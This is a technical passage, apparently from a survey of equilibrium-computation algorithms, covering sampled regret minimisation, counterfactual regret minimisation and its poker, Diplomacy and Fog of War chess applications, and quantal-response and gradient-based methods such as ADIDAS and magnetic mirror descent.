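The guaranteed convergence can be very slow. The proof requires a learning rate of at most $1/(880\,LB\omega\kappa)$, where $L$ and $B$ measure how quickly payoffs change and how large they are, $\omega$ depends on the regulariser, and none of the four constants is below 1. Even if all of them and $\gamma$ equalled 1, dividing the divergence by ten would take about 1.8 million rounds. And $\gamma$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The zero-sum game with the small parameter $\delta$, in which optimistic FTRL takes arbitrarily long to settle, is harmonic because it has an equilibrium that uses all actions. The linear rate therefore applies to it, but $\gamma$ must approach zero as $\delta$ does.

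## How do they handle games too large to store or enumerate?

Regret matching (RM) and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) also work with estimated payoffs, so players can sample entries from a payoff table that is too large to read in full. In sequential games with too many complete plans to list, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a separate copy of RM at each decision point.

### Three ways to obtain a player's payoffs

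In the 21-bot version of Diplomacy, computing the exact expected payoffs of one player's actions means reading all 1.8 billion of that player's entries in the table every round.

Gemp and colleagues compare this with two cheaper estimates. One draws a single action for each opponent from that opponent's current strategy, then looks up what each of the player's own $m$ actions earns against the draw. The other also draws one of the player's own actions, $b$, uniformly at random, and reads a single payoff. If $\hat{a}_{-i}$ stands for the opponents' sampled actions, the estimate is

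$$\hat{u}(a) = \begin{cases} m\,u_i(b, \hat{a}_{-i}) & \text{if } a = b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $m$ makes up for the rounds in which the player draws a different action.

Suppose Column plays uniformly in the running game, so that Row's exact payoffs are (1/2, 0). If Row looks up both actions against one sampled action of Column's, the estimate is (2, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. If Row reads a single payoff, the estimate is (4, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) or (0, 2) with equal probability. Both estimates average to (1/2, 0), so they are unbiased, but the variance of the first entry is 2.25 when Row looks up both actions and 4.75 when Row reads a single payoff. In general, reading a single payoff multiplies the expected square of each entry by $m$, the number of actions, so the variance rises roughly in proportion to $m$.

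The payoffs can also be samples. In the 21-bot game, the result of a single game between the bots is an unbiased estimate of a win rate, so an algorithm that learns from sampled payoffs doesn't need 150 games for every outcome.

### Why an unbiased estimate is enough

RM's regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, including noisy ones, so a player who feeds estimates into RM has low regret as measured by those estimates. The player's true regret differs from this, but the expected difference is zero in every round because the player chooses a strategy before drawing the sample. Positive and negative errors therefore largely cancel when summed over rounds. After $T$ rounds, the total error is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average error per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

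Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, turn this argument into a theorem that covers any deterministic no-regret algorithm and any unbiased estimate. Let $R^T(a)$ be the true regret for not always playing action $a$, and let $\tilde{R}^T(a)$ be the same regret computed from the estimates. With probability at least $1 - p$,

$$R^T(a) \le \tilde{R}^T(a) + (M + \tilde{M})\sqrt{2T \ln \frac{1}{p}}.$$

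Here $M$ is the largest possible difference between two strategies' true payoffs in a round, and $\tilde{M}$ is the corresponding maximum for the estimated payoffs. The bound applies to one action chosen in advance. To cover whichever of the $m$ actions turns out to be best, we can apply it to each of them with $p/m$ in place of $p$, which changes the logarithm to $\ln(m/p)$.

The table shows what this guarantees for RM in the 21-bot game, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The target is an average regret of 0.01 for one player, and the sampled versions reach it with probability 99%.

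| Payoffs used in each round | Payoffs read per round | Range of estimates | Rounds | Payoffs read in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expectations | 1.8 billion | 0 to 1 | 210,000 | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| All own actions, sampled opponents | 21 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 million | 32 million |
| One own action, sampled opponents | 1 | 0 to 21 | 332 million | 332 million |

Sampling the opponents multiplies the number of rounds by about seven, but the whole run then reads less than 2% of the payoffs that a single exact update needs. Also sampling the player's own action takes more work in total, at least according to these worst-case bounds, but it is still useful when a player can observe only the payoff of the action taken.

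Optimistic algorithms converge at a rate of $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum games, but the extra error from sampling payoffs cancels this advantage. With sampled payoffs, the theorem guarantees only a $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for any algorithm.

In 1995, Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan showed that sampling makes it possible to solve these games approximately without reading the whole payoff table. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their randomised algorithm finds ε-optimal strategies in expected time of order $(m+n)\log(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$. Like multiplicative weights, it weights actions exponentially. In each round it samples an action for each player and reads only the matching row and column. With a million actions per player, the table has a trillion entries, but the algorithm reads about two million per round. Grigoriadis and Khachiyan also proved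 that randomness is essential, since any deterministic algorithm must examine a constant fraction of the table in the worst case, even for a rough approximation.

### Reducing the variance with baselines

A baseline is a guess $b(a)$ at what each action is worth. The player uses the guess for every action and corrects it only for the sampled one. If $q(a)$ is the probability of sampling action $a$, the estimate is

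$$\hat{u}(a) = b(a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a \text{ sampled}]}{q(a)}\big(u_i(a, \hat{a}_{-i}) - b(a)\big).$$

The correction has the right expected value for any baseline, so the estimate is unbiased even if the baseline is inaccurate, and an accurate baseline keeps the correction small. For example, if two actions always earn 10 and 9 and the player samples one of them at random, the estimates without a baseline are (20, 0) or (0, 18), depending on which action is sampled. With a baseline of 9.5 for both actions, they are (10.5, 9.5) or (9.5, 8.5). The estimates average to (10, 9) in both cases, but the baseline reduces the variance of the first entry from 100 to 0.25.

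Martin Schmid and colleagues applied baselines to sampled CFR in 2019, using running averages of earlier samples as the guesses. They reported that this cut variance by a factor of a thousand and made the algorithm about ten times faster. The lower variance also made it practical to combine sampling with CFR+, which uses RM+. Noise is a particular problem for RM+ because resetting negative totals to zero erases the effect of unlucky samples but keeps that of lucky ones. This raises the totals of actions that have no real advantage.

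In a second theorem by Farina and colleagues, the extra error depends on the total variance of the estimates. If that variance is small enough, the extra error grows like $\log \log T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A sequential game can have far more complete plans than decision points, or information sets, each of which groups all the situations that a player cannot tell apart. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, which has 288 decision points but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic plans.

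Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR to avoid this explosion. At each decision point $I$, the algorithm gives every action a counterfactual value,

$$v_i(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h, a).$$

The sum runs over the situations $h$ that make up $I$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves that lead to $h$. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices. The term $u_i(h, a)$ is the expected payoff if the player takes action $a$ at $h$ and everyone then follows their current strategies. An ordinary RM update then uses these values as the payoffs of the actions at $I$.

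We can extend the running game by giving Row two decisions. Row first chooses whether to enter the game or stay out, and staying out gives both players 0. If Row enters, both players choose actions from the usual table. The original game is worth 1/5 to Row, so in equilibrium Row enters.

Both players start from uniform play at every decision point and update simultaneously. Against Column's uniform strategy, Row's two actions inside the game earn 1/2 and 0, and Row's current mixture earns 1/4, so the new regrets there are 1/4 and −1/4. At the earlier decision, entering is worth 1/4 and staying out is worth 0. Row enters half the time and earns 1/8, so the new regrets are 1/8 for entering and −1/8 for staying out. Column's regrets inside the game would be −1/4 and 1/4, but Column reaches this decision only if Row enters, so CFR multiplies them by Row's probability of entering, 1/2, which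 gives −1/8 and 1/8.

| Round | Row enters | Row's first action, if inside | Column's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In round two, Row enters and loses 1, so in round three Row mostly stays out. Row's regrets inside the game still change by their full amounts in that round, while Column's change by only an eighth of theirs. If CFR multiplied Row's regrets by Row's own probability of entering, Row would hardly learn to play better inside, and so would have little reason to enter again.

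A short calculation shows why these separate updates control the regret of the whole plan. Let $e^t$ be Row's probability of entering in round $t$, $v^t$ the payoff of Row's current mixture inside the game, and $u^t(a)$ the payoff of action $a$ inside. Compared with Row's actual play, the plan "enter and play $a$" gains

$$u^t(a) - e^t v^t = \left[u^t(a) - v^t\right] + \left[v^t - e^t v^t\right].$$

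The first bracket is the new regret for $a$ inside the game, without any factor of $e^t$. The second is the new regret for entering. Over all rounds, the plan's total regret is the sum of one regret total from each decision point, so the best plan's regret is at most the sum of the highest positive totals at each point. After two rounds, Row's highest totals are 1.75 inside the game and 0.875 at the entry decision. Row's actual regret is 1.875, which is below their sum of 2.625.

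Zinkevich and colleagues prove the same inequality for any number of decision points, as long as players never forget what they knew or did. If player $i$ has $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ decision points with at most $m$ actions each, and payoffs have range $L$, CFR's average regret is at most

$$\frac{L\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

CFR's regret bound and memory use both grow in proportion to the number of decision points, not the number of plans. In two-player zero-sum games, the regret bound implies that the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

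In a game tree, the average strategy at each decision point weights each round's strategy by the player's own probability of reaching that point in that round. Over the first three rounds of the example, Row's weighted average probability of playing the first action inside the game is 0.78, while the unweighted average is 0.54. Round two gets the most weight because Row was certain to enter the game in that round.

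Any no-regret algorithm could in principle run at the decision points. But FTRL might need a different learning rate at each one, because payoffs and the probability of reaching a point can vary widely across the tree. Nguyen and colleagues point out that RM avoids this problem.

### Sampling the tree

Basic CFR visits the whole game tree in every iteration. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues showed in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009) that it can visit a random part of the tree instead. Its estimates of the counterfactual values are unbiased if it divides each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it. They called the method Monte Carlo CFR and analysed two main versions.

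External sampling explores all of one player's own actions but samples a single action wherever chance or an opponent moves. The probability that the sample reaches a situation $h$ therefore equals $\pi_{-i}(h)$, the weight in the counterfactual value. Dividing by the sampling probability cancels this weight, so the estimates stay within the range of the game's payoffs. In round three of the example, the sample would have Row enter with probability 1/8, and external sampling would then add Column's full regrets. Otherwise, it would leave Column's regrets unchanged.

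Outcome sampling follows a single path from the start of the game to the end. It needs no knowledge of the opponent's strategy beyond their observed moves, so a player can use it while playing. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses it to learn without a perfect simulator of the game. The player keeps exploring by sampling each action from a mixture of the current strategy and the uniform strategy.

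The drawback of sampling is high variance. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that the probability of a path typically falls exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the algorithm often divides by a tiny number. If a player makes 20 decisions and samples uniformly among three actions at each, any given sequence of their moves has a probability of about one in 3.5 billion.

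Lanctot and colleagues measured the time per iteration on games with tens of millions of nodes.

| Game | Basic CFR | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game) | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |

If the players make roughly equal numbers of decisions, external sampling visits on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ of a tree's $N$ nodes per iteration. Lanctot and colleagues proved that it needs only a constant factor more iterations than basic CFR. That factor depends on the probability $p$ of failure, and their error bound grows like $\sqrt{1/p}$. Farina and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)}$. If we lower the accepted risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million, the old term grows a hundredfold and the new one by a factor of 1.7. (Their proof treats the best plan in hindsight as if it had been fixed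 in advance. Covering all plans at once adds the logarithm of their number but does not affect the improvement in $p$.)

For outcome sampling, Farina and colleagues construct a "balanced" exploration strategy that keeps the player's own sampling probabilities from getting too small. The extra error in the bound is still proportional to the size of the players' strategies. In a 13-rank version of Leduc poker, this error is about 6,000 times as large as for external sampling, although the measured difference was much smaller.

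Farina and colleagues also ran FTRL on the whole tree with sampled payoffs. With external sampling, FTRL matched or beat Monte Carlo CFR in most of their games, but usually only at the best of four learning rates. With outcome sampling, Monte Carlo CFR did better overall.

Ordinary external sampling draws an outcome independently each time it visits a chance event. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) replaces these draws with correlated ones and leaves the regret estimates otherwise unchanged.

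### Replacing the tables with neural networks

Sampling shortens each iteration but does not reduce the number of regret totals that CFR must store. The traditional remedy is abstraction, which merges similar situations, such as poker hands of similar strength, into one decision point. Neural networks can instead learn which situations are similar.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses external sampling to collect estimated regrets and trains a network to predict their average at any decision point. A network that minimises squared error learns the mean of its noisy examples, so unbiased samples are suitable training data. RM then converts the predictions into a strategy. Average regrets work as well as totals here because RM depends only on their proportions. A second network learns the average strategy. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) similarly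 uses one network for regrets and another for the average strategy.

The network's errors are harder to deal with than sampling noise. If it consistently overrates an action, the error recurs in every iteration and does not average out. The regret bound for the neural version therefore contains a term for prediction error that more iterations do not remove. High variance also makes training harder, especially with outcome sampling. *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) addresses this by training partly on the network's own estimates for later decisions.

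### Poker

Zinkevich and colleagues first used CFR on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They merged card sequences to reduce about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points to 57 million, and sampled the cards in each iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 of the abstract game's 1.65 trillion states. After 200 million iterations, the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet a perfect opponent within the abstract game could win less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand against its strategy. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. After two billion iterations, the perfect opponent's winnings fell to 2.2 thousandths per hand.

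The general regret bound is too loose to be of much use for a run of this size. With 57 million decision points divided between the players, it allows an average regret of about a thousand times the payoff range after two billion iterations, even without sampling. A poker-specific bound is tighter, but the convincing evidence comes from measuring exploitability directly. That measurement also covers only the abstract game. In the full game, Zinkevich and colleagues could show only that their program beat other programs.

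Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit hold'em without merging strategically different hands. After accounting for symmetries, the game has $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ decision points. Compression reduced the storage needed for the regrets and strategies from 262 terabytes to under 11. They used CFR+ with full passes through the tree because they had found it needed considerably less computation than sampled CFR. The run took 68 days on 4,800 processors, according to Tammelin and colleagues.

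"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" defines a game as "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Over that many hands, even a perfect opponent would need an edge of about a thousandth of a big blind per hand for the results to be statistically significant. The paper's strategy, Cepheus, could lose at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. Of the large systems described here, Cepheus is the only one whose distance from equilibrium has been measured in the full game.

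Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, has around $10^{161}$ decision points. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals at it in 2017, and their later program Pluribus beat top professionals at the six-player version. Both programs used versions of Monte Carlo CFR to compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then refined it during play by solving smaller subgames without sampling. For Libratus, CFR's equilibrium guarantee applies only to the simplified games it solved. Pluribus has no such guarantee even for its simplified games, because they have more than two players. The evidence that either program plays the full game well comes from its matches.

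### Diplomacy

In no-press Diplomacy, seven players give orders to all their units simultaneously and cannot talk. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with many units can have too many combinations to list. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduced each turn to a small normal-form game. They trained a network on 46,148 human games and used it to propose a few likely actions for each player, usually five times as many as the player has units. To value a combination of the players' actions, their program SearchBot simulated the next two or three movement phases with the network choosing everyone's moves, then used the network to estimate the final scores.

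SearchBot ran sampled RM on this game. In each iteration, every player draws an action, and the algorithm compares each player's candidate actions against the others' draws. With 15 candidates per player, there are about 170 million combinations, but an iteration needs only 105 evaluations. A turn took 256 to 4,096 iterations and 2 to 20 minutes.

In 116 anonymous games on a popular website, SearchBot scored 26.6%, where an average player scores 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. Two of the world's best players, each playing alone against six copies of SearchBot, averaged 5.7% over 35 games, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the network without search.

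Although RM has no Nash guarantee with seven players, Gray and colleagues found that its average strategies came close to a Nash equilibrium within the small games for each turn. They took the candidate actions and the simulated future as given when measuring this, and in some endgames the candidates included no action that could prevent a loss. In the full game, they could train an exploiting opponent only against a faster, weaker copy of SearchBot. The opponent scored at least 42% against six such copies, so the copy was far from equilibrium, though SearchBot itself was probably harder to exploit.

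SearchBot plays from the last iteration's strategy rather than the average. Sampling helps to justify this choice because the last strategy depends on random draws that opponents cannot see, so they effectively face a mixture over all possible runs. On the first turn of the game, a single run's last strategy had an exploitability of 0.0088, compared with 0.00065 for its average strategy. Mixing the last strategies of 1,024 runs lowered exploitability to 0.00038.

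### Fog of War chess

Players in Fog of War chess see only the squares their pieces can move to. The number of positions a player considers possible often reaches a million. Poker programs also reason about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Doing this fully could involve $10^{18}$ positions in Fog of War chess, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

The program Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, samples at most a few hundred of the possible positions. It builds a game tree from these and from its calculations on the previous move, leaving out positions that matter only for higher-order reasoning about what the players know. It then solves the tree with predictive CFR+, which runs predictive RM+ at each decision point, while other processes extend the tree.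 A conventional chess engine evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked player 16 games to 4. These matches show that it plays better than people, but they do not measure its distance from equilibrium.

No available theorem covers the complete Obscuro program. It leaves out positions that can affect the right decision, so even a perfect solution of the reduced tree would not always give an equilibrium strategy. It also uses current strategies from alternating predictive CFR+, which have no general convergence proof. Before moving, it restricts its choice to at most three of the most likely actions. This restriction has no equilibrium guarantee either, but the version with it scored 70.2% against the version without it.

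## How do gradient-based and quantal-response methods search for an equilibrium?

Under regret matching (RM) and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), each player pursues only their own payoff. Gradient-based methods instead treat the Nash gap as a loss and change all the players' strategies together to reduce it. Quantal-response methods first solve an easier, noisier version of the game, then gradually remove the noise. Several algorithms combine the two.

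### Descending on the Nash gap

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which Row and Column play their first actions in the running game. The Nash gap is then

$$\max(3q - 1,\; 1 - 2q) - \min(3p - 1,\; 1 - 2p).$$

This function is convex and reaches zero only at $p = q = 2/5$, so descending in ever smaller steps converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. The gap is convex in every two-player zero-sum game. If both players receive Row's payoffs instead, the gap is zero at three separate points and positive between them, so it cannot be convex. In general-sum games, descent can therefore stop at a local minimum where the gap is still positive.

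Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, minimise the sum of the players' best-response payoffs:

$$\text{NashD}(x) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}).$$

If the payoffs always add up to zero, NashD equals the Nash gap. Other games can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who has a single action and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs. The dummy cannot deviate, so NashD in the enlarged game equals the Nash gap of the original game.

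Their theorem guarantees convergence at a rate of $1/T$ if the players' payoff functions are convex. Few games meet this condition, because expected payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities, such as $5pq$ in the running game, and these products curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The proof only requires each player's payoff to be convex in the other players' strategies, which holds in two-player zero-sum games. But in a general-sum game, the dummy player's payoff must be convex in all the real players' strategies together, so the total payoff must contain no such products.

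The proof also assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but in the running game, the slope of the gap with respect to $q$ jumps from −2 to 3 at the equilibrium, $q = 2/5$. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the general-sum games the method is meant for, and the $1/T$ rate is unproved even in zero-sum games.

The same two difficulties arise in other work. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* notes that the gap is hard to optimise with gradients because it contains a maximisation. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (2025) considers games where each player minimises a convex cost. It minimises a function derived from the Nikaido–Isoda function, which is another name for the gap. The method needs an extra regularity condition to ensure that a point with zero gradient is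 an equilibrium, and each step requires an approximate best response for every player.

### Why sampling biases the gap

Wang and colleagues compute exact expected payoffs, which is impossible in a very large game. Sampling the payoffs instead works well for RM and FTRL because their regret depends linearly on the payoffs, so sampling errors cancel on average. But the Nash gap contains a maximum, and the maximum of a noisy estimate is too high on average, so sampling overestimates the gap.

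Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Column always receives 0 and Row's payoffs are as follows.

| | Column: first action | Column: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: first action** | 0 | 0 |
| **Row: second action** | 1 | −2 |
| **Row: third action** | −2 | 1 |

If Column plays both actions equally often, Row's three actions earn 0, −1/2 and −1/2 on average, so the first is best. But if we sample one action from Column and compute Row's best response to it, we get the second action half the time and the third half the time, never the first.

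The profile in which Row plays the first action and Column mixes equally is a Nash equilibrium, so its gap is zero. But the best response to a sampled action always appears to earn 1, so the estimated gap is 1 in every sample, and averaging repeated estimates still gives 1. Averaging the payoffs before taking the maximum reduces the error, but only gradually. With two samples the estimated gap is 1/2 on average, and with ten it is still 0.07.

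A descent method that uses such estimates would move away from this equilibrium. It would not have this problem at the pure equilibrium where Row plays the second action and Column the first, because neither player randomises there.

### Quantal response equilibria

A softer best response reduces the bias. Instead of playing only the best action, the player gives each action a probability that rises with its payoff. A temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how random the choice is. If every player responds to the others in this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE):

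$$x_i(a) = \frac{e^{u_i(a,\, x_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b,\, x_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

This is the logit form of the QRE, and its right-hand side is the softmax function. Multiplicative weights uses the same function, but applies it to total past payoffs instead of payoffs against the other players' current strategies.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a statistical model of how people play and fitted it to experimental data. A QRE is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game where each player receives a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of their own strategy, $S(x_i) = -\sum_a x_i(a) \ln x_i(a)$.

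In the game where Row has three actions, the average response to a single sampled action gets closer to the correct response as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Row's first action, from samples | Row's first action, from exact payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

At high temperatures the softmax function is almost linear, so the sampling errors nearly cancel, but the player's response is almost uniform. (For sampled payoffs at a temperature of 10, Gemp and colleagues print 0.42, but the formula gives 0.34.)

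### The path from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium

At infinite temperature, every player chooses uniformly among their actions. As the temperature falls, players respond more strongly to payoff differences, and at zero the QREs reach Nash equilibria. The table shows this path for the zero-sum running game.

| Temperature | Row's first action | Column's first action | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
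| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 |

The gap is bounded at each temperature $\tau$ because a player's QRE strategy maximises payoff plus an entropy bonus. This bonus is zero for a single action and at most $\tau \ln m$ for any strategy over $m$ actions, so a player can gain at most $\tau \ln m$ in payoff by switching to a single action. In the running game, the gap is therefore at most $2\tau \ln 2$, or about 0.14 at a temperature of 0.1.

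The path also selects an equilibrium when there are several. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games, a single path leads from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium, which they call the limiting logit equilibrium. In the shared-payoff version of the running game, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.51 at a temperature of 10 and 0.94 at a temperature of 1, and the path ends at the equilibrium where both always choose it. Two more QREs appear below a temperature of about 0.73 and lead to the other two Nash equilibria, but neither connects to the path from uniform play.

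The selected equilibrium need not be the best one for the players. Suppose each of two players can take a safe action that always pays 3, or a risky one that pays 4 if both take it and 0 otherwise. The risky action earns only 2 on average against uniform play, so the path leads to the equilibrium in which both play safe, although both would earn more in the equilibrium where they take the risk.

### Following the path exactly

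One way to search for a QRE is to guess a profile and repeatedly replace it with everyone's softmax responses to it. According to *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, this will not find a solution in general. In the running game, it works at a temperature of 2, but at a temperature of 1 the profiles spiral away from the QRE because each player overreacts to the other's last change.

Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses a more reliable method by Theodore Turocy. Its logit solver starts from uniform play and repeats two steps:

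1. The predictor uses differential equations that describe the path to estimate the next point on it.
2. The corrector uses Newton's method to move that estimate back onto the path.

The path can bend back on itself, so the solver may temporarily have to raise the temperature to keep following it. Gambit therefore measures its steps by distance along the path (0.03 for the first step, by default) rather than by the change in temperature. It stops when no player can gain more than a set fraction of the game's payoff range by changing strategy.

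Gambit's tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* applies the solver to a version of matching pennies. Row wins 1.1141 if both players choose their first action and 0.2785 if both choose their second. Column wins 1.1141 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, Row plays each action with probability 0.5 and Column plays the first with probability 0.199986. The solver's answer matches these probabilities to at least six decimal places. Along the solver's path, Row's probability of playing the first action starts at 0.5, is about 0.60 at a temperature of 0.2, and then returns to 0.5.

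Exact path-following needs the whole payoff table, because both steps use expected payoffs and their derivatives. Gemp and colleagues note that the largest games in Turocy's original experiments had five players with two actions each, or two players with 20 actions each.

### ADIDAS

Gemp and colleagues replace the exact calculations with samples in an algorithm called ADIDAS, short for "average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling". It follows the QRE path by minimising the Nash gap of the game with entropy bonuses. If $\text{BR}_i$ is player $i$'s softmax response to the others' current strategies, that regularised gap can be written as

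$$\mathcal{L}^\tau(x) = \tau \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a) \ln \frac{x_i(a)}{\text{BR}_i(a)}.$$

The inner sum is the relative entropy between the player's strategy and their softmax response. The gap is zero exactly when the two are equal for every player, which is the condition for a QRE.

The algorithm starts with uniform strategies, a temperature of 100 and payoff estimates of zero. Each round has five steps.

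1. Every player samples an action from their current strategy.
2. For each ordered pair of players $i$ and $j$, the algorithm looks up what $i$ would earn for every combination of $i$'s and $j$'s actions, while everyone else keeps their sampled action. This gives a table of $m \times m$ payoffs.
3. Averaging such a table over $j$'s current strategy gives an estimate of what each of $i$'s actions earns. The algorithm blends it into a running average $y_i$ of earlier estimates.
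4. Using the running averages in place of the exact payoffs, the algorithm takes a gradient step that lowers the regularised gap.
5. If the estimated gap is below a threshold, the algorithm halves the temperature.

In the running game, with a threshold of 0.01 and exact payoffs, uniform play would pass the test at temperatures of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5, so the temperature would fall quickly at first. At lower temperatures, the strategies have to move away from uniform play before the algorithm can halve the temperature again.

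The pairwise tables are necessary because the gradient has two parts. At low temperatures, player $i$'s strategy moves in the direction

$$u_i(\cdot, x_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}^j\, (\text{BR}_j - x_j),$$

where $H_{ij}^j$ is the table of $j$'s expected payoffs for each combination of $i$'s and $j$'s actions. The first part raises $i$'s own payoff, as in ordinary gradient ascent. The second makes it less attractive for the other players to deviate, which can cost player $i$ something.

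Updating one player's strategy in ADIDAS requires the other players' payoffs, so ADIDAS is not an uncoupled rule, and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for uncoupled rules doesn't apply to it. This requirement also means that ADIDAS suits a solver with access to everyone's payoffs, but not a player who has to learn during play.

### What the ADIDAS theorem leaves out

Gemp and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler version with exact gradients, which lowers the temperature in small steps and runs gradient descent after each one. They make four assumptions:

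- The path from uniform play has no branches.
- It has no turning points, so the temperature never has to rise.
- The QREs on the path do not move too fast as the temperature changes.
- Around each QRE on the path, there is a region of at least some fixed size from which gradient descent leads back to it.

With small enough temperature steps, the last QRE is then always a good enough starting point for finding the next one, and the algorithm converges to the limiting logit equilibrium. The first assumption holds in almost all games. The second is more restrictive, because turning points can occur even in games without any special structure. Turocy showed that none occur above some temperature, which depends on the game.

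The theorem does not cover the sampled algorithm. Its payoff estimates become accurate if it averages many samples while the strategies stay almost the same. However, a softmax of noisy averages is still biased when the number of samples is finite. The bias grows as the temperature falls, so it is worst near the Nash equilibrium the algorithm is looking for. The strategies can settle at a local minimum with a positive gap if noise, bias or abrupt temperature changes push them off the path.

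### Magnetic mirror descent

In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to multiplicative weights is enough to reach a QRE. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, call their algorithm magnetic mirror descent. It adds a second penalty to mirror descent, which pulls the player towards a fixed strategy $\mu$, the magnet:

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_x \left\{ \sum_a x(a)\,u^t(a) - \tau\, \text{KL}(x \,\|\, \mu) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(x \,\|\, x^t) \right\}.$$

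Here KL is relative entropy and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The solution has a closed form:

$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto \left[ x^t(a)\, \mu(a)^{\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta u^t(a)} \right]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 0$, this is multiplicative weights. With a uniform magnet and a uniform start, applying the update repeatedly gives

$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\left( \eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{u^s(a)}{(1+\eta\tau)^{t-s+1}} \right).$$

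Magnetic mirror descent is therefore FTRL with an entropy regulariser and discounted past payoffs. At a learning rate and temperature of 0.1 each, payoffs from 100 rounds ago count for about 37% as much as the latest ones. Over a long run, the weights on past payoffs add up to $1/\tau$, so if the payoffs converge, the formula becomes the softmax response at temperature $\tau$. Discounting also limits how large an action's accumulated disadvantage can become. In the games where old payoffs keep plain FTRL from adapting, that disadvantage grows without limit.

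Sokota and colleagues prove that when both players update simultaneously with exact expected payoffs, their current strategies converge to the QRE at a linear rate. If $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff in the table, the relative entropy between the QRE and the current strategies shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\tau$ per round. Without the entropy bonus, the players go back to cycling.

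The guaranteed convergence is much slower at low temperatures. In the running game $L = 2$, so the largest permitted learning rate is $\tau/4$. At a temperature of 1, dividing the relative entropy by ten takes at most 11 rounds, but the QRE has a Nash gap of 0.196. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap is 0.032 and the same reduction in relative entropy takes up to 923 rounds. At 0.01, the gap is 0.003 and the reduction takes up to about 92,000 rounds. Making the QRE's gap ten times smaller therefore requires about a hundred times as many rounds, as it does with the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound for average strategies.

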